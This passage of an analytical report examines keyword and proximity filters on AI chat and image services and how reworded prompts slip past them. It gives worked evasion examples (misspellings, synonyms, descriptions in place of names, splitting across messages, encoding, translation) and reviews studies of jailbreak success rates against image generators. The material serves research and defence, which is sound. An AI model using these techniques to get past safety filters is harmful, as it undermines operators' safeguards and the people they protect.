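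Two further remarks came in the last review, and ishaan-jaff merged the code without acting on them. The first was that the filter would block a therapist's request to analyse a patient's unconscious, because "analyse" is on the first list and the French words for "unconscious" and "subconscious" are on the second. Those words are listed because Article 5 bans subliminal manipulation. The second remark was that the software converted the user's text to lower case but not the entries on the second list, so an entry with a capital letter, such as a name typed in the usual way, would never match. This template was unaffected because it was written entirely in lower case.

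### Filters made for names

Some products treat names as a separate problem. LiteLLM's *v1.81.14* release notes describe a new filter that looks for competitors' brand names, and variations of them, in the model's responses. The filter is meant to stop a company's own chatbot from recommending a rival, so the response matters more than the user's question.

LiteLLM reports no misses and no false positives for its new filters on its own tests. The release notes give detailed results for the filters that block requests for financial advice (207 cases) and insults (299 cases), but not for the name filter. Because the developer chose the test cases, these results show only that the rules handle phrasings the developer thought of.

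Protect AI's *Ban Competitors Scanner* describes a filter that uses a trained model to find the words in a prompt that refer to organisations. The filter compares only those words with the customer's list of competitors and, if it finds a match, either flags the prompt or removes the name. If a rival company were called Harbour, a plain keyword filter would block "Draw a harbour at dusk", but this one should let it pass because the model wouldn't recognise an organisation in it. The customer still has to list the common variations of each name, and a description such as "the firm with the blue anchor logo" contains no name to compare.

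Neither filter pairs a name with another term. They look for the name itself, wherever and for whatever reason it appears.

### Where a distance window reaches prompts

Data-loss prevention is the clearest documented way of applying a distance window to generative AI. Microsoft lets organisations apply Purview's sensitive information types to prompts in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. If a prompt contains a listed type of data, Copilot gives no response and doesn't use the data in a search. Microsoft says the check evaluates the text the user typed, before any processing.

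If Copilot applies the full definition of a sensitive information type, including its character window, the distance between two pieces of text can determine whether Copilot answers. Microsoft's usual window is 300 characters, so the distance would rarely matter in a short prompt.

Google's Model Armor service screens prompts and responses, and Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* explains how to connect it to a Sensitive Data Protection template. That doesn't establish whether the hotword windows Google Cloud documents for these templates also work on prompts.

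A developer's forum post, *Model Armor Not Detecting PII When Sensitive Values Lack Context*, reports that Model Armor masked an Indian identity number after the word "Aadhar", the name of the identity scheme, and a card number after "He paid with", but didn't mask the same numbers when they were sent alone. The cause could be a rule that requires a nearby keyword or a trained model that uses context, and a handful of prompts isn't enough to tell which.

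The table sets out what the documentation supports for each filter:

| Filter | What it matches | Where it runs | Can it pair a name with a term? | Distance window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock word filter (AWS) | exact words and phrases | prompts and responses | no | none |
| Azure blocklist (Microsoft) | exact text or regular expressions | prompts and responses | by regular expression | only if the customer writes one |
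| API7 keyword rule | literal text or regular expressions | requests and responses | by regular expression, within one message | only if the customer writes one |
| Kong prompt guard | regular expressions | user messages | by regular expression | only if the customer writes one |
| LiteLLM policy template | paired word lists | set by the operator | yes | apparently one sentence |
| Purview rule for Copilot (Microsoft) | types of sensitive data | prompts | built for data and supporting evidence | in characters, set in the data type |

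### The names ChatGPT could not print

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it couldn't print the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, stop when it reached the name, and show an error message. Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Some of these people had an obvious reason to be on a list. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery case he had helped expose. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented against him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again. The company didn't publish the list or the rule behind it.

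ChatGPT had already begun to write when it was stopped, so the filter was checking the output. The answer broke off at the name whatever the conversation was about, which suggests that the filter searched for a fixed phrase rather than judging the content. A filter of this kind blocks the name without requiring any other word nearby, so it stops correct biographies as well as false accusations.

A true pairing rule is harder to recognise from outside. If an image service accepts "Captain Marlow" and "cigarette" separately but rejects a prompt containing both, the cause could be a co-occurrence rule, a proximity rule, a semantic classifier (a trained model that classifies text by meaning) or a refusal by the image model's own safeguards. A word rule becomes more likely if the service also rejects a prompt in which Marlow refuses a cigarette. If it allows that prompt but rejects one in which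 he smokes, the block probably depends on meaning. Only a block that disappears when harmless words separate the two terms, and returns when the terms are closer together, points to a proximity rule. Even then, a classifier could be reacting to the extra words.

### Midjourney, music and video

Midjourney at first relied on a list of banned words that it did not publish in full. Users worked out parts of the list from rejected prompts, and by early 2023 they had found that it included anatomical words such as "placenta". Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the ban on such words as temporary while the company improved its AI. The list also included Xi Jinping's name, and the service refused prompts for him while it still drew other heads of government.

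Later in 2023 Midjourney moved most of this filtering to an AI moderator that evaluates the prompt as a whole, so a word can now be allowed in one sentence and blocked in another. Old user-made lists of banned words are therefore a poor guide to the current service. A rejected prompt no longer shows that any single word in it is banned, or that anyone wrote a rule against that combination of words.

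Music and video services are more likely to publish their rules about names than to explain how they enforce them. Suno, which generates songs, said in 2024 that it doesn't allow prompts that refer to specific artists. OpenAI launched the video model Sora 2 in 2025 with a block on public figures, except those who had agreed to appear through a consent feature. In these statements, neither company said whether it checks for names with a list, a classifier or both, or described a rule based on the distance between words.

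### China's required keyword libraries

China is unusual in telling AI companies how large their word lists should be. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document with basic security requirements for generative AI services. It calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week.

The library has to cover 17 risks. Eight concern content that the document treats as contrary to "core socialist values" and need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine concern discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the provider chooses how to distribute the other 7,500.

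The document names both keywords and classification models as possible ways to filter training data and check what users type. To limit excessive blocking, it also requires providers to keep a set of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those in a test. A provider that met the keyword quota by banning thousands of common words would risk failing this test.

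A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The size of a library is a poor guide to its rules, because an entry could be a single word or a combination like those Citizen Lab found on WeChat. TC260-003 does not specify a distance between words.

Finished products can restrict answers at several layers. In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw it begin to answer political questions, then delete the text and replace it with a message that the topic was beyond its scope. This suggests that the app checked the output separately from the model. DeepSeek also released the model for download, and people who ran it on their own computers no longer saw answers vanish. The model still often declined such questions or repeated the official position, because of its training rather than a keyword list on the company's servers.

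## Why can a reworded prompt pass the filter and still be understood by the model?

"Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette" and "Draw Captain Marlow having a smoke" describe the same picture. The filter compares the letters in each prompt with its lists, and only the first contains "cigarette". The image model has learned from a huge number of captioned pictures which words go with which images, so it will probably draw much the same thing for both.

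M is the set of prompts that would make the model draw Marlow smoking, and L is the set of prompts that the rule blocks. The filter misses prompts that are in M but not in L. Prompts in L but not in M are false positives, such as the one for the anti-smoking poster. The operator can edit L by changing the lists or the window, but M depends on the model and changes whenever the operator installs a new one.

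In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) describe a similar mismatch on social media, where people disguise words so that human readers understand the message but moderation software doesn't. They borrow the linguist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and the bystanders who overhear, with the software as the bystander. In an image service, the addressee is also a machine. This is easier for the user because only the model has to understand the prompt, and the picture immediately shows whether it did.

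Fillies and colleagues express the sender's problem as a choice of how much disguise, d, to apply. The best choice maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

where U is the share of readers who still understand the message and D is the probability that the software detects it. Against a trained classifier, D tends to fall gradually as the disguise gets heavier. Against a fixed list it drops from 1 to 0 with the first change that breaks the match, when U has hardly moved. If a one-letter change leaves the model with a 95% chance of understanding, the product jumps from 0 to 0.95, and any further disguise can only lower it. A user who wants to get past a plain word list therefore has no reason to write anything obscure.

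### Three conditions

The Marlow rule blocks a prompt only if all of these are true:

1. The prompt contains a listed name.
2. The prompt contains a restricted term.
3. The two are at most five words apart.

A prompt gets through if any of them is false. In the examples below, Marlow always wears a red coat and carries a one-eyed gull on his shoulder.

| Prompt | What changed | Name found | Term found | Distance | Filter |
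|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette | – | yes | yes | 3 | blocks |
| Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarete | spelling | yes | no | – | allows |
| Draw Captain Marlow having a smoke | synonym | yes | no | – | allows |
| Draw the red-coated sailor with the one-eyed gull, smoking a cigarette | description for the name | no | yes | – | allows |
| Draw Captain Marlow on the deck of his ship at sunset, smoking a cigarette | words farther apart | yes | yes | 11 | allows |
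| Zeichne Kapitän Marlow mit einer Zigarette | language | yes | no | – | allows |

Suppose each condition holds for 90% of the prompts that ask for Marlow smoking, and the conditions fail independently. The rule then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of those prompts. A ban on the name alone depends only on the first condition, so it would catch 90%, but it would also block every harmless prompt that names Marlow. Each condition an operator adds to spare harmless prompts also gives unwanted prompts another way past the filter.

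### Altered spelling

A misspelt word no longer matches the filter's keyword, so "cigarete" fails the second condition and a misspelt "Marlow" would fail the first. Normalisation can undo the changes its designers foresaw, such as a zero in place of an "o", but it doesn't restore a missing letter.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A familiar word may be a single token, while a misspelt one usually breaks into several. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how three Llama models reassemble these pieces. They shuffled some of the inner letters in words of at least ten letters, then compared the model's internal representations of the scrambled and intact words at each layer, or stage of processing. At the start the two representations were unrelated. By the last layer, their similarity was close to 1 for words with a quarter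 of their inner letters shuffled, but only about 0.5 for fully shuffled words. Blanking out the surrounding sentence made little difference, so the model seems to recognise the word mainly from the letters left in place.

Context matters more when scrambling a word's inner letters makes it indistinguishable from another word, as with "form" and "from." In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found only 1,372 such words among the roughly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus. When they removed these words from 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, an older language model, choose between the candidates, it picked the right one 96.6% of the time. But the rest of each sentence was intact, so a prompt with every word scrambled would be harder.

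*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos lowered performance in every model family tested, and more on reasoning than on simple classification. With heavy typos, the Qwen family's accuracy on a set of reasoning problems fell from around 40% to around 27%. A request for a sailor with a cigarette doesn't need that kind of reasoning, so a typo or two should make little difference.

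Names are harder to disguise without confusing the model, at least with older image models. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Playground v2.5 the names of 50 famous characters, and it drew about 30 of them recognisably. When they replaced one random letter in each name, it drew 8 recognisably, and when they replaced three, only 1. A user who misspells "Marlow" may get past the rule but receive a picture of somebody else. If a language model rewrites the prompt first, as in ChatGPT, it may correct the name before the image model receives it.

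Fillies and colleagues disguised up to five important words in each of 20 false statements about COVID-19, using seven kinds of disguise, and had seven language models judge whether the results contained misinformation. With five words respelled in the simplest way, GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the statements. A keyword list containing only the ordinary spellings would have missed the respelled words. Words that appear in no dictionary, or that mix letters with digits, still stand out in a log, even if nobody knows what they mean.

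### Rewording

Replacing the name with a description makes the filter's first condition fail, and replacing the restricted term with a synonym makes the second fail. Operators can add synonyms to the list, but English has many ways to say that someone is smoking, and several use words that an operator would hesitate to restrict. For example, restricting "smoke" to catch "having a smoke" could also block prompts about smoke from a ship's funnel.

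Descriptions work because an image model learns to associate a character with his features as well as his name. Captions that mention Marlow will often mention his coat and his gull too, so the model learns to connect them all. If nearly every red-coated sailor with a gull in the training data is Marlow, a prompt for such a sailor is likely to produce him. He et al. found that 60-word descriptions without the name produced about 48% of the characters they tested. Some characters needed only two generic keywords, and the words that most often accompanied a name in a large collection of image captions were especially effective.

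Whether the model recognises a subject from a reworded prompt depends on how famous the subject is. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026 with 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Better-known subjects appeared recognisably 1.7 times as often as lesser-known ones, although the services refused requests for them only 1.2 times as often. If only a few thousand people have heard of Captain Marlow, the description will probably produce a generic sailor. The user could add detail until the picture looked right, but the likeness would then come from the prompt rather than the model's training.

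Recognisable images of real people seem to be the hardest to obtain. In the tests by Hoag and colleagues, celebrities had by far the lowest rate of recognisable results, even though the services refused prompts for them less often than for most other categories. A costume is easy to describe, but a written description of a face usually fits thousands of people.

A description that leaves out the subject's name contains very little for a filter to match. On average the models refused only 7–8% of such prompts, while the three strictest services refused about 80% of those that gave the name. Every word in a description may be ordinary, but the combination of attributes points to one character, and the finished picture shows who it is. Neither shows what the user intended, because someone who has never heard of Marlow could also ask for a sailor with a red coat and a gull. Hoag and colleagues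 treat such accidents as a separate scenario from deliberate attempts.

Private code words are the most extreme form of rewording, and they hide the meaning from both the filter and the model. Suppose a group of friends agrees that "lighthouse" means "cigarette". The prompt "Draw Captain Marlow holding a lighthouse" passes the filter, but the model draws a man holding a lighthouse because it has never learned the friends' code. If the prompt explains the code, the filter can match words in the explanation.

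Fillies and colleagues measured this loss of meaning. When they replaced one word in a statement with an unfamiliar code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word in only 40% of cases. All seven models failed to recover most of the replaced words after about one substitution, but they kept flagging most of the statements as misinformation until roughly two to four words had been replaced. A detector can therefore flag a sentence without being able to decode it. However, the models had been told to look for misinformation, and the rest of each sentence still suggested it. A picture request with one strange noun offers much less evidence.

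### Splitting

The third condition fails when a user spreads the request out, intentionally or not. The extra words in the sunset prompt put the pair outside the window but barely change how the model interprets the request. He et al. found that adding unrelated words such as "dancing" to a prompt that named a character generally didn't change how many characters the model drew.

The same happens when Marlow is mentioned in one message and the cigarette in the next, if the filter checks each message separately. The model can still connect the two if it receives the earlier messages or is editing the picture it has just made.

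The model fails to connect the two halves of a request when it doesn't receive the earlier one. A new conversation usually starts without the text of the old one, so "his" in "Put a cigarette in his hand" refers to nobody. A single long prompt can cause the same problem. Stable Diffusion models, for example, have a 77-token limit, so a mention of a cigarette after a long description of the harbour may be cut off before the model processes it.

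Splitting a request across messages leaves the clearest record of any way to get past the rule, because the name and the term both appear in the conversation, correctly spelled and in order. The operator can find them by widening the filter's window, without adding new words to its list. In a long conversation, though, a wider window also gives unrelated words more chances to match.

### Encoding and translation

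Encoding replaces letters or groups of letters with other symbols according to a fixed scheme. Neither "Marlow" nor "cigarette" then appears in the prompt, so the first two conditions fail and there is no distance to measure for the third. The filter would have to decode the text before matching it. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, class encoding as a way past the first keyword check and attribute its success to a gap between surface filtering and semantic understanding.

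A language model may be able to read an encoded passage if its training data contained many examples of the scheme alongside ordinary text. It is more likely to fail with rare schemes and long passages, and one wrong letter in a decoded name can make the character unrecognizable. An image model that receives the encoded text directly, without a language model to decode it first, will probably treat it as noise. Encoded text also tends to be conspicuous because ordinary image requests rarely contain it, so an operator can flag a passage that resembles no human language without decoding it.

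Translation changes the words but often leaves names alone. The German prompt in the table still contains "Marlow", but it passes because the list has "cigarette" and not "Zigarette". French also uses "cigarette", so the filter blocks "Dessine le capitaine Marlow fumant une cigarette", where the two words are three apart. It allows "Dessine le capitaine Marlow en train de fumer une cigarette", which means the same, because "en train de", the usual French phrase for an action in progress, adds three words and brings the distance to six. An operator who chose the window by testing English sentences might never notice this difference.

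A model trained on many languages will understand all three prompts, but one trained mainly on English captions may recognise only the name and draw Marlow without his cigarette. The language of a prompt is easy to detect but a poor sign of evasion, since most people who write to the service in German are German speakers who aren't trying to avoid the filter.

### What changes as models improve

A weak model gives a word filter some accidental protection. If the model can't draw Marlow from a misspelt name or process German, prompts that rely on these disguises fail even if they get past the filter. A better model removes this protection because it can handle more spellings and languages, and longer conversations. The set M grows while L stays the same, so a model upgrade can make an unchanged blocklist less effective.

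The ability to understand altered text doesn't grow uniformly with model size. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that larger models generally did better on text with typos but still lost accuracy. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the two smaller Llama models' internal representations of even badly scrambled words moved steadily closer to the original meaning. The largest model's representations moved away from it again in the last layers, perhaps because the model confused the scrambled words with different ones.

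A language model's ability to recover meaning is just as useful to whoever runs the filter. He et al. asked a language model whether each of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary image prompts resembled any copyrighted character. It recognised 93.7% of the descriptions, none of which a list of names would have matched, and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts came from a general collection, so they probably included few close calls, such as an unrelated sailor in a red coat.

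ChatGPT's prompt rewriter appears to use the same ability. He et al. worked with a version of its instructions that users had extracted, which may not match the original exactly. That version directs the rewriter to replace a public figure's name even if the user has misspelled it.

Even when the filter is a trained model, a reworded prompt can pass if the generator understands it and the filter doesn't. This may happen when the generator is much larger than the filter. Operators have a reason to choose a small, fast filter, because it has to run on every prompt. A filter as capable as the generator would miss fewer of these prompts, but it would cost more to run.

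### Coded speech on social media

People were rewording text to get past automated filters well before they wrote prompts. On social media the practice is called algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get round moderation. According to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), users mainly want to avoid specific words that a filter could recognise, so they change spelling, sound and meaning.

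Some people who use coded language want to spread harmful material. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examines 1,755 potentially harmful videos for teenagers from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or transcripts, and many of these were everyday phrases with a second meaning. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted only the codes they recognised. Since the sample was limited to potentially harmful videos, it doesn't show what share of all coded speech is harmful.

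Others reword their posts to avoid being blocked by mistake. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in Britain and found that people from marginalised groups often felt the platform had censored posts that followed its rules. The survey recorded what users believed, not what TikTok's software did, and a company spokeswoman has called such fears misplaced. But the belief alone can change how people write. Users can't see the list of blocked words, so they guess from videos that disappeared or drew few viewers, and they may avoid words that were never on it.

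*They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, by Calhoun and Fawcett, traces coded language on TikTok to moderation that falls disproportionately on marginalised users. It also describes how the language spread to posts that were at little risk of removal, where people use it for wordplay or social commentary, or to show which side they are on. People who write this way every day may well do the same in a prompt, without knowing whether the service has a word filter.

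News organisations also disguise sensitive words to avoid being flagged. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's reports on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. In response, her team puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words. It avoids substitute words because these are often specific to one language or group, and Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages.

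## How often does rewording succeed in controlled tests?

When researchers replace listed words with synonyms, a plain word list misses nearly every prompt. In tests of complete image services, success rates range from almost zero to about three in four, probably in large part because the researchers counted different things.

### Three kinds of success

Suppose a tester writes ten reworded requests for a picture of Captain Marlow smoking, and eight get past the word filter. The model refuses one of the eight and the output check stops another, so the tester receives six pictures. Three show Marlow smoking, and the other three show an unknown sailor or Marlow without a cigarette.

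The tester could truthfully report a success rate of 80%, 60% or 30%. Only the 80% figure, called the bypass rate, measures the word filter. It is the share of prompts the filter should have stopped but didn't. The 30% figure measures the whole service, including how well the model understood the request. Attack studies usually report this kind of figure and call it the attack success rate.

The number of tries also matters, because an image model starts from random noise and draws something different each time. If every picture had the same independent chance p of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be

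1 − (1 − p)^n

In Mustafa and colleagues' study of plain-language rewording, the best method succeeded 54.95% of the time with one picture per prompt and 74.47% with four. If every picture had an independent 55% chance of success, four tries would succeed at least once 96% of the time. The smaller increase suggests that some prompts work nearly every time and others hardly ever. A headline could still give the same method's success rate as either 55% or 74%. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters treat dialect, removes this element of luck from part of its comparison by starting both prompts in a pair from identical noise.

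Somebody, or more often some software, then has to decide whether each picture breaks the rules. If r is the true share of rule-breaking pictures, t the share of those that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly counts, then

measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × f

A judge with t = 90% and f = 10% correctly flags 90% of the pictures that break the rules and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If 70% of the pictures break the rules, the measured success rate is 66%, which is close to the true rate. If only 2% do, the measured rate is 11.6%, and more than four in five of the counted successes are mistakes. A mediocre judge therefore inflates the measured success rate most in tests of well-defended services, where real violations are rare.

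Automated judges also miss violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested image classifiers on pictures they had already labelled as breaking a rule. Q16, which Mustafa and colleagues also used, recognised 94.8% of the terrifying images but only 10.3% of those with copyrighted cartoon characters. A small vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, recognised 71.0% of all the pictures when given only general definitions of the categories, and 91.8% when its instructions listed the visual details to look for.

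The choice of test prompts can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues ran several public collections of risky prompts through the same eight image models. With a collection called I2P, 32.0% of the pictures counted as risky. With the researchers' own collection, from which they had removed prompts that failed to produce the intended content, the figure was 74.1%. The measured success rate against a filter that blocked nothing could therefore be about one-third or three-quarters, depending on the collection used.

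### Word lists against synonyms

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest test of a word list, because their main experiment scores only whether each prompt is flagged. They had a language model write prompts based on 723 harmful concepts, then write a harmless version of each with the concept removed. They also made two disguised versions of the harmful prompts, one replacing the concept with a synonym and the other with computer-generated text meant to have the same effect on the image model.

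Each filter classified the prompts as harmful or harmless. The table shows the share each filter classified correctly for 145 concepts that the researchers had excluded from the training of their own filter, Latent Guard. The word list used substring matching. The researchers used BERTScore, an existing measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each prompt with the listed concepts.

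| Filter | Explicit wording | Synonyms | Computer-generated disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| BERTScore | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Half the prompts were harmless, so a filter that let everything through would score 50%. The word list's 48.2% is therefore much worse than it looks. If b is the share of harmful prompts that a filter blocks and f the share of harmless ones, then

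accuracy = (b + 1 − f) / 2

For explicit wording, 89.5% accuracy means that the share of harmful prompts the list blocked (b) was 79 percentage points higher than the share of harmless prompts it blocked (f). For synonyms, b was 3.6 points lower than f. Both tests used the same harmless prompts, so f didn't change and b fell by 82.6 points. Since b can't have started above 100%, the list blocked at most 17.4% of the prompts with synonyms, which means a bypass rate of at least 82.6%. Liu and colleagues write that almost all such prompts passed, which puts the rate near 100%.

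A longer list, made up of the 578 concepts the researchers had used for training, did better on synonyms. Its accuracy on them was 54.9%, and the share of harmful prompts it blocked fell by about 51 points instead of 83. Liu and colleagues point out that some of the synonyms were on the list. But its accuracy on explicit wording was only 80.5%, lower than the short list's, likely in part because a longer list also matches more harmless prompts.

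The language model caught more of the computer-generated disguises than of the plain requests, perhaps because the strange text looked suspicious. Its scores are weak evidence about current filters because it was a small model, with seven billion parameters, and today's models are far more capable. The word list's scores are still relevant because substring matching works as it did in 2024.

Liu and colleagues built the test themselves and used a language model to generate the synonyms, so real users might reword prompts differently. They also tried the filters on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing collection of prompts from real users, who hadn't written them to defeat this particular list. The list of 578 concepts classified 47.2% of the prompts correctly, compared with 79.4% for Latent Guard. When the researchers generated images from the prompts each filter allowed and used blank images for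 the blocked ones, image classifiers marked 31.5% of the resulting images as inappropriate with the word list and 2.9% with Latent Guard. Ordinary variation in wording was apparently enough to get a large share of these prompts past the list.

### A list that already contains the answers

Zhang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result a year later. Their collection has 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including political figures and copyrighted cartoon characters. They added different filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image model, and generated two pictures per prompt. They counted a prompt as a success if either picture showed the forbidden content.

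| Filter | All categories | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 82.6% | 91.4% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 3.0% | 17.8% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 58.8% | 30.7% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Image classifier Q16 | 51.0% | 79.0% | 75.7% |
| All four filters | 8.9% | 3.0% | 17.7% |

The keyword list beat every other single filter, and by a wide margin for cartoon characters. However, the researchers had built it from the test prompts, because existing public lists covered too few of the risks. It contained every name in the prompts for political figures, logos and cartoon characters, and the 20 most frequent risky words for each of the other categories. The experiment therefore measures how well a list works when the operator knows almost every word in advance and nobody tries to avoid those words.

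Filters needed much longer keyword lists for names than for other subjects. A single keyword was enough to detect about 90% of prompts about bloody scenes or drug crimes. Prompts for political figures or logos share no such word, so a filter has to list each figure and logo. The text classifier didn't solve this problem either, because it was trained to recognise offensive language, and a prompt for a cartoon character usually contains none.

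*T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports two sets of results that conflict, so its exact percentages need some caution. In one, the keyword list detects 99.8% of the prompts about political figures and all of those about cartoon characters. At most 0.2% of the political prompts and none of the cartoon prompts could then have produced a picture, but the filter test puts these figures at 17.8% and 3.0%. The two results can't both be true of the same list and the same prompts. The gap between using this list and using no filter is large in either case.

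Zhang and colleagues then disguised the prompts using five attack methods from earlier studies. One method, which replaces risky words with invented ones, often got past the keyword list in several categories but did worse than any other method against the text classifier. Methods that had a language model express the request indirectly, for example through metaphor, did well against the text classifier. Testing only one kind of disguise can therefore make either filter look better than the other. Using all four filters together helped, but some prompts still got through.

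### Characters without their names

A prompt that leaves out a character's name gets past a filter that blocks listed names by definition. All the 60-word descriptions that He and colleagues tested would have passed such a filter. With the image model Playground v2.5, however, they produced only 24 of the 50 characters (48%).

That 48% depends on a well-chosen description. The researchers generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how closely the image model's text encoder, which interprets the prompt, associated them with the character's name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters and the bottom-ranked ones only 16. A casual description would probably do worse than the best of 100, although users can look at the result and try again.

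He and colleagues also simulated ChatGPT's prompt rewriter, this time rewording prompts to keep the character out of the image. The average number of recognisable characters fell from 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character no longer named it, but they contained more of the words that usually accompany its name in image captions, which the model had learned to connect with the name.

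The researchers then added a negative prompt, a list of things the image model should avoid. With the character's name and ten associated keywords on that list, rewriting left only about 4 of the 50 characters recognisable. The combination also worked on three other open image models, but less well on the video model VideoFusion, where the number of recognisable characters fell from about 28 to 11. The researchers assumed that the service already knew which character the user had in mind, which is hard to work out when the prompt contains no name.

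GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, judged whether each picture showed the character and was right 82.5% of the time. At that rate, it would misjudge about 9 pictures in 50, so the difference between 30 characters from names and 24 from descriptions is less certain than the fall from 30 to 4.

DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew both characters from indirect descriptions. These examples come from He and colleagues, who do not report how often such descriptions worked overall.

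### Attacks on whole services

In an April 2026 study, Mustafa and colleagues tested five kinds of rewording that need no special software. They made 150 attempts with each kind on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, and success rates ranged from 49.3% to 74.0%. Those services may use word lists, classifiers, model refusals and output checks, and the results don't separate their effects. The results also don't include a success rate for direct requests on the same services, so they can't show how much the rewording contributed.

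The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers relied on existing safety classifiers and their own inspection. Four of the twenty percentages for these services give a count ending in a half when converted to attempts out of 150 (63.00%, for instance, is 94.5 attempts), perhaps because the researchers averaged two judgements.

The study's most-quoted figure, 74.47%, comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion. That test used Q16, a filter that checks the finished picture, so the figure doesn't measure success against a word filter. Against the same image filter, SneakyPrompt, an automated attack method from 2023, succeeded for 35.2% of prompts, and the strongest automated method succeeded for 83.9%.

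*RISE* (September 2026) reports far lower rates. Its automated method succeeded at most 13% of the time on DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and people confirmed the violations. The researchers wrote strict criteria for each category of forbidden content and checked their automatic judges against human labels. Under the same judging, earlier methods with reported rates of up to about 30% fell to nearly zero. The judges in earlier studies had either missed real violations or counted harmless borderline pictures as successes.

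The two studies differ in their prompts, forbidden content and standard of proof. They also tested different services, except for Google's models, which appear in both, possibly in different versions. Their results therefore don't show that services became five or six times safer between April and September. The table shows what each of the main figures measures.

| Test | What the prompt had to get past | What counted as success | Rate |
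|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, synonyms | word list | the filter allows the prompt | 82.6–100% |
| Zhang and colleagues, original wording | word list made from the test prompts | forbidden content in at least one of two pictures | 11.9% |
| He and colleagues, descriptions | no filter | a recognisable character | 48% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | image check | forbidden content in at least one of four pictures | up to 74.47% |
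| Mustafa and colleagues, hosted services | all the service's checks | forbidden content, by classifier and inspection | 49.3–74.0% |
| *RISE* | all the service's checks | a violation confirmed by people | up to 13% |

Only the top two rows test a word filter on its own, and only the first of those involves rewording. The range in the first row is calculated from the published accuracy scores, and the other rows give rates the researchers reported directly.

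Success rates also go out of date. According to *RISE*, operators often block prompts that have worked before. An old method may then fail because the service blocks its known examples, even though a new prompt based on the same idea still works. Operators also change the filters themselves. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT Images 2.5 that version 2.0, released earlier the same year, didn't have, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the other.

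Results for open models have a different limit, because most laboratory studies of attacks on image models test a few standard ones, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Models, Open Risks*. Four of the studies above use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, partly because researchers want to compare their results with older work. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models were generally better at drawing forbidden content. Without any filter, 79.0% of their prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92.3% on Stable Diffusion 3. An attack success rate measured on the older model could therefore understate the rate on a newer one with the same filter.

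### Rules that pair a name with a term

None of these studies tests a rule that blocks a name only in combination with a restricted term. Such a rule can't block more prompts than a plain list of the same terms, because it adds a condition for blocking. If synonyms get at least 82.6% of prompts past the list, they get at least that share past the rule.

In return, the pairing reduces false positives. To measure this, researchers would have to run a plain list and a paired rule on the same harmless prompts, including some that contain both the name and the term.

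## What have audits and incidents shown about filters in public services?

Unlike the test filters that researchers build themselves, a public service's filter is hidden, and its operator can change it overnight. Outsiders learn about these filters from audits and incidents. In an audit, they send a planned set of prompts and count the responses. In an incident, a picture that a filter should have stopped turns up in public.

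### What each kind of evidence can prove

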